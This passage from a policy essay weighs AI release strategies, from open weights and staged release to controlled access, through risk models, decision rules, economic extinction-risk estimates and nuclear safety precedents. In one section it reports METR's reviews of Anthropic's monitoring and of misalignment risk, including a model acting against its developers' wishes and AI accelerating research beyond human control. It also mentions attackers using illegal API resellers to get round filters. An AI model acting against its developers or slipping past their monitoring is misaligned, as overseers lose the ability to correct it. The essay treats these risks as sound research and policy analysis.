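where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. The table shows the result after one year for three cases. The first uses the rates in Commey's illustrative baseline, under which skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43.

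| Case | Added to skilled attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes a little faster | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes much faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first case, publication helps defenders more, because more of the skilled attackers would have had a substitute anyway. The other two cases favour attackers. The table leaves out opportunists, who have few skills and would misuse a model if it were easy to get. They have almost no substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model.

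The full model compares four policies:

- Controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and monitors use.
- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before its weights become public.
- Immediate publication with default safeguards, which skilled users can remove but which still deter some casual misuse.
- Immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

With Commey's baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, and controlled access is third. The window's length depends partly on an arbitrary two-year limit, so it is not a recommendation. Commey also tries 2,048 other combinations of inputs. Publication with safeguards ranks first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

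Those percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Knowing which inputs change the answer is more useful, so the next table shows how often controlled access wins when one input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
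|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunists | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible one-time loss from controlled access, such as a breach at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

In this model, opportunists and lost benefits matter more than hostile governments, which are often the focus of debates about open models. The share of combinations in which publication with safeguards wins rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the contribution of volunteers and small organisations goes from the bottom to the top of its range.

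### How much loss the model allows for

None of these results applies directly to an irreversible catastrophe. Commey includes a one-time loss from publishing weights that nobody can recall, and sets it at 0.38 for publication with safeguards. That policy's ordinary benefits are 0.34 a year, so the assumed loss equals little more than one year of benefits. If the loss were 0.73, controlled access would beat immediate publication with safeguards in the baseline. If the loss were about three times the original figure, controlled access would also beat the defender-first window.

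The effect is clearest when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because withholding then deprives defenders of a tool without weakening that state. Commey discounts the future steeply, at 35% a year, so a permanent gain of 1 unit a year is worth about 2.9 units today. Publication is worthwhile if the expected one-time loss is smaller than that. If the possible loss were 10,000 times the yearly gain, publication would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of that loss by less than about 1 in 3,500. A developer can therefore accept everything in Commey's analysis about attackers and substitutes and still refuse to publish an AI model if it believes the model could help someone start a pandemic.

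The model also gives a way to judge a head start like the one Anthropic gave defenders in April. A window of τ years helps only if defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and skilled attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*⁻⁽μ⁺λ⁾τ)

At the baseline rates, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time and a two-month window about 32%. If attackers find substitutes eight times as fast as defenders deploy protection, even an unlimited window succeeds only one time in nine. In practice, defenders got more than two months, because Fable 5 was released with hacking filters still in place and without its weights. Nobody has measured the real rates, so we can't tell from these percentages how much protection Anthropic's restriction provided.

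Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer one policy over another. Controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it improves security, and a developer may publish weights to attract customers while the harm from misuse falls on others. Commey therefore warns against treating a company's preferred policy as evidence of what is best for society.

### What attackers used in late 2026

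The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided some evidence on substitutes in November 2026, when it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These resellers sell access to a developer's hosted model without permission. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI let them work faster, at lower cost and with more persistence.

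Attackers clearly have other options for this kind of attack. Tighter filters on Fable 5 would not stop someone who runs an open model, and banning suspicious customers does little if they can buy access from a reseller. Filters remain more effective than access limits against resellers because the developer can still screen the requests.

The report doesn't rule out that safeguards on the most advanced models prevent some attacks. Attackers may use open models because they can't get access to the best ones, or because open models are cheap. The absence of new weaknesses could mean that safeguards kept the strongest flaw-finding tools away from attackers, or that old weaknesses were enough. The people a safeguard protected are as hard to identify as the victims of a delayed drug, because no one can observe an attack that never happened.

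Defenders were benefiting from AI at the same time. Earlier that month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects an organisation only once someone installs it, and attackers were getting in through weaknesses that organisations had left open. The NCSC's advice in *One does not simply defend agentically* is based on the premise that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. In Commey's terms, the rate at which defenders deploy protection may be low even when they have good models, which weakens the security case for giving more people access.

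The evidence may also become outdated quickly. By December, NCSC was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risk for every organisation. Safeguards that add little protection against attacks on old weaknesses could matter much more once a model can reliably find new ones and exploit them without help.

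### When a model is safe because it is weak

METR's October 2026 review raises the same problem for the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes. The review attributed Anthropic's low risk mainly to its models' limited abilities. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

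When a developer decides whether to loosen a safeguard, it matters why the risk is low, because the total alone doesn't show how much a more capable model could raise it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and, if it is able, a 1% chance that it tries and the safeguards fail. The risk is 1 in 10,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able, the risk rises to 1 in 200 even though the safeguards haven't changed. Now suppose instead that the first model already had a 50% chance of being able, but alignment and safeguards left only a 1 in 5,000 chance that it would try and succeed if able. The risk is again 1 in 10,000, but greater ability could at most double it.

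A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond people's control. For this review, METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

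Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk report, that models' relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A safe record with one model is therefore weak evidence for loosening the safeguards on a much stronger one. A developer can reasonably narrow a filter or reduce monitoring when a model is too weak to do great harm, but it should reconsider that decision for the next model. The record on ordinary false alarms applies better to stronger models, because a question about lab results is no more dangerous when a stronger model answers it.

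## Decision rules compared on one example

Different rules for deciding whether to release an AI system that may be dangerous can lead to opposite decisions from the same facts.

Suppose a developer must decide what to do with a new AI system for one year, after which everyone will know whether it is dangerous. The developer can release it to everybody, release it in stages, or hold it back.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
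|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 600,000 lives saved | 8 billion lives lost |
| **Staged release** | 300,000 lives saved | 0.8 billion lives lost in expectation |
| **Hold** | 0 | 0 |

If the system is dangerous, a developer releasing it in stages has a 90% chance of seeing a warning and stopping in time. Otherwise everyone dies, so the expected loss is 0.8 billion lives.

### Expected value

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous. Holding is worth zero, and the expected numbers of lives saved by the other two options are

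Release now: 600,000(1 − *p*) − 8,000,000,000*p*

Staged release: 300,000(1 − *p*) − 800,000,000*p*

Full release saves 300,000 more people than staging if the system is safe and kills 7.2 billion more if it is dangerous. Full release is therefore best only when *p* is below about 1 in 24,000. Staging is best from there up to about 1 in 2,700, and holding is best above that.

The earlier break-even risk of 1 in 13,000 came from comparing full release only with holding. A developer that can also release in stages should demand stronger evidence of safety before a full release, but it can start a staged release on weaker evidence.

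### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the developer compares only the worst outcome of each option. Both kinds of release could kill billions of people and holding kills nobody, so the developer holds, and would do so even if the chance of those deaths were one in a trillion.

Minimax regret accounts for forgone benefits. Regret is how far an option's result falls short of the best option's result in the same circumstances. The developer finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

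| | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 0 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| **Staged release** | 300,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion |
| **Hold** | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

The developer holds under this rule too, but the two rules lead to different choices when the harm is smaller. Suppose a dangerous system would kill 10,000 people instead of 8 billion. Maximin still favours holding, because 10,000 deaths are worse than none. Minimax regret now favours full release, because the largest regret from full release is only 10,000 lives, compared with 600,000 from holding. For ordinary products, minimax regret is the more sensible of the two rules, because wrongful restriction can easily do more harm than wrongful release.

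### A risk ceiling

A regulator could instead cap the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and let the developer do anything under the cap. The developer could then release the system in full at any *p* below 1 in 10,000. But full release is worse on average than staging when *p* is above 1 in 24,000, and worse than holding when *p* is above 1 in 13,000. At 1 in 12,000, for example, full release would lose about 67,000 lives on average, while staging would save about 233,000.

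The ceiling is also too loose for staged releases. A staged release of a dangerous system ends in catastrophe a tenth of the time, so the ceiling allows it until *p* reaches 1 in 1,000. But by expected value, the developer should hold once *p* reaches 1 in 2,700.

Lowering the cap would fix this example, but a cap of 1 in 10,000 would be too strict if the system would save ten times as many lives. Full release would then be the best option up to a risk of about 1 in 2,400.

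Small risks also add up. If 100 releases each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a related danger. If developers look only at marginal risk against a baseline, such as a competitor's latest model, the total risk can climb unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving.

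### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the answers change under three other assumptions, taken one at a time.

| Rule | Original example | Holding carries a 1 in 5,000 risk | *p* is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Holding loses 40 years of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release below 1 in 24,000, stage up to 1 in 2,700, then hold | Stage up to 1 in 420 | Depends on the weight given to each end | Stage up to 1 in 35 |
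| Maximin | Hold | No answer | Hold | Hold |
| Minimax regret | Hold | Hold | Stage | Hold |
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Release allowed up to 1 in 10,000, staging up to 1 in 1,000 | Holding breaks the ceiling | Depends on which estimate counts | No change |

**Holding also carries risk.** Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that a careless rival or an engineered pandemic kills everyone during the year, and that a safe system would prevent this even in a staged release. Holding then results in 1.6 million more deaths on average. Staging is now better than holding for any *p* up to about 1 in 420, but the threshold for full release stays at 1 in 24,000 because staging prevents the outside catastrophe as well as full release does.

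Maximin no longer distinguishes between the options, since every one could now end with everyone dead. Minimax regret still favours holding unless the outside danger exceeds about 9%. A ceiling that covers all causes of catastrophe would forbid holding, because its risk of 1 in 5,000 is twice the permitted level.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider the outside danger tiny compared with the risk from AI itself. They write that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural dangers, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. Starting from 300,000 years, that gives a yearly risk between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3,000. This hardly matters to someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, but it is large enough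 to change the decision in this example. Their estimate also leaves out careless rivals, whose systems may be the greater danger.

**The probability is a range.** Suppose experts agree only that *p* lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Expected value favors releasing at the low end and holding at the high end. Someone who thinks the two ends are equally likely should use the average, about 1 in 2,000, and hold. Someone who gives the low end nine times as much weight gets about 1 in 9,200 and should stage the release.

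Minimax regret now favours staging. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, holding forgoes the 520,000 lives that full release would save on average. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, staging loses 500,000 lives on average and holding loses none. The largest regret is therefore slightly smaller for staging than for holding, and about 7.4 million for full release. The result is fragile, because raising the top of the range to 1 in 900 would make holding the better choice again.

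Ziosi and colleagues point to another method for this kind of uncertainty, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, without first settling on one set of probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues say the method's suitability for advanced AI is largely untested, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly with high uncertainty and unquantifiable harms.

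**The benefits are lost for good.** The original example covers one year, after which people can start using a safe system. But a temporary hold might become a permanent ban, or the only company able to build the system might close. If the system would have saved 600,000 lives a year for 40 years, a permanent hold forgoes 24 million. A staged release loses only 300,000 of these, in the first year. The risk that a hold becomes permanent makes the case for staging over holding much stronger, but it doesn't change the case for full release over staging.

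### When the benefit is money

In the payoff table, saving twice as many lives is twice as good. But people also hope that AI will make them richer, and the value of that extra wealth depends on the curvature of utility, which Weitzman called α. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. Above 1, welfare approaches a maximum as consumption grows.

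The economist Charles Jones shows how much depends on this number. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published in 2024, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, about six times the $40,000 or so that the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money, so the left-hand side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

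At a curvature of 1, the left-hand side rises very slowly. People should keep using the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times as rich and would have run a one in three risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, and they should not start at either curvature.

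Jones also considers a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. It also includes Growiec and Prettner's results for AI that raises growth to 30% a year, with future welfare discounted at 3%.

| Curvature | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: infinite consumption at once | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
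|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | – |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. Halving the death rate justifies far more, because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer. The strongest case for accepting risk is therefore medical, as it was in Bostrom's model.

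Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves them, discounting less raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But the 91%, like Bostrom's 97%, comes from comparing adopting AI with never adopting it.

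Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as a realistic curvature, so they conclude that AI with an extinction risk above 0.28% is not worth building. At a curvature of 2, their limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's, mostly because they place a much higher value on being alive. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, based on the roughly $10 million that US agencies assign to a life. Growiec and Prettner assume that welfare is zero when consumption is at a bare minimum, and their results fit a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's figure of six, their formula would give a limit of about 16% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% limit is therefore weak evidence for strictness, although in both models curvature makes wealth a poor reason to risk extinction.

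### Paying to lower the risk

A developer or government can also spend money to reduce *p*. In the original example, staging is best at a danger of 1 in 15,000 and saves about 247,000 lives on average. If safety work halved the danger to 1 in 30,000, full release would be best and save about 333,000. At $10 million a life, the extra 87,000 lives would be worth about $870 billion.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much a whole country should spend, counting only people alive today. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per person. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

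His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Adding concern for one future generation the size of today's population raises optimal spending to 29.5% of output.

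These inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline, safety spending would not be worthwhile if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. The case for a large budget, like the case for a delay, therefore depends on how productive safety work is.

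Growiec and Prettner report even larger numbers. At a curvature of 1, they find that it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But this is the most it would be worth giving up for complete safety, and nobody knows how to achieve that. Jones's method is more useful for setting a budget because it accounts for how much risk each dollar removes.

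### Where fixed limits come from

Other industries have long used numerical limits on catastrophic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Unlike a single ceiling, this middle band takes costs and benefits into account.

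The US nuclear figures took decades to develop, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. Until 1975, engineers had no method for calculating the odds of an accident, so they designed plants to withstand hypothetical accidents based on cautious assumptions. In 1976, the official advisory committee on reactor safety proposed that a serious accident, about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

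After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the committee drafted a fuller set of goals. One was that large-scale melting of a reactor's fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee added a separate limit on the chance that a melt would release a lot of radioactive material, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to prove that melts were much rarer than that.

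The committee also considered the alternative to nuclear power when setting its limits. Pollution from a coal plant generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant generating the same amount. It treated choosing such criteria as mainly a social and political task, and the NRC later instructed its staff to describe its safety goals as "goals" rather than limits.

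### Why limits are hard to verify for AI

In the nuclear industry, experience can reveal that an estimate of meltdown risk is badly wrong. With about 400 reactors in the world, a rate of one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years would mean about one every 25 years. Several meltdowns in a decade would show that the real rate was higher. This check would not work for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

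Testing can't easily replace experience. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A developer can run that many chatbot conversations, but it can't repeat the release of a powerful system that many times under independent conditions.

Koessler and colleagues add that engineers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could make their own estimates or bring in outside assessors. They could also ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing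 it, so that no single assessor controls the final number.

For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company would work out how skilled a model must be in an area such as biology before the estimated risk exceeded the limit, and then test for that skill. This is practical because skills are easier to test than risks. But how dangerous a skill is depends on who has access to the model, so a company that forgets the underlying risk may set the threshold in the wrong place.

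Few companies had stated such a risk limit by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate. Almost all scored below 10%, and Meta scored highest at 22%. xAI named a level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no company combined severity with probability. Without a probability, outsiders can't tell whether a company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of that harm or only a 1 in a million chance.

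### Who should accept the risk

Suppose the 600,000 people saved by full release are patients who would otherwise die this year. Release is worth almost any risk to them, but the other 7.9994 billion people gain nothing from it and so have no reason to accept any risk. If nobody knew who would fall ill, each person would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being saved and could reasonably accept a risk up to that level, which is the same as the break-even risk.

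If everyone voted purely out of self-interest once they knew who was ill, they would allow no risk. Requiring every person's consent would also block release, even though the patients never consented to going without treatment. People exposed to the risk can reasonably demand a say in the rule before anyone knows whom a particular decision will help.

People who share in the benefits may still disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to take the risk. In his simple model with a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of about 11%, while someone with twice the average should accept none. This assumes that AI would raise everyone's consumption at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would bear the risk without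 the gains that would justify it.

In practice, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide for everyone. They think these people are unusually willing to take existential risks and may also feel pressured by competition. Jones's 2025 paper adds that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", or large effects on people outside the company. It suggests considering a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, though such a tax would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

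Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set that level, and note that nuclear regulators have consulted the public when choosing theirs. Setting it before a company submits its risk estimate makes it harder for the company to argue that whatever risk it found is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also rejects leaving acceptable failure rates to engineers or to companies that certify themselves. It calls for public deliberation to settle the rates, which standards bodies would then turn into technical requirements.

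A national regulator answers to only some of the people a global catastrophe would kill. A US regulator answers to about 4% of them. It can decide for Americans whether a cancer detector is safe enough for American hospitals, but other governments would have to agree before it could say that the people exposed to a risk of extinction had accepted that risk.
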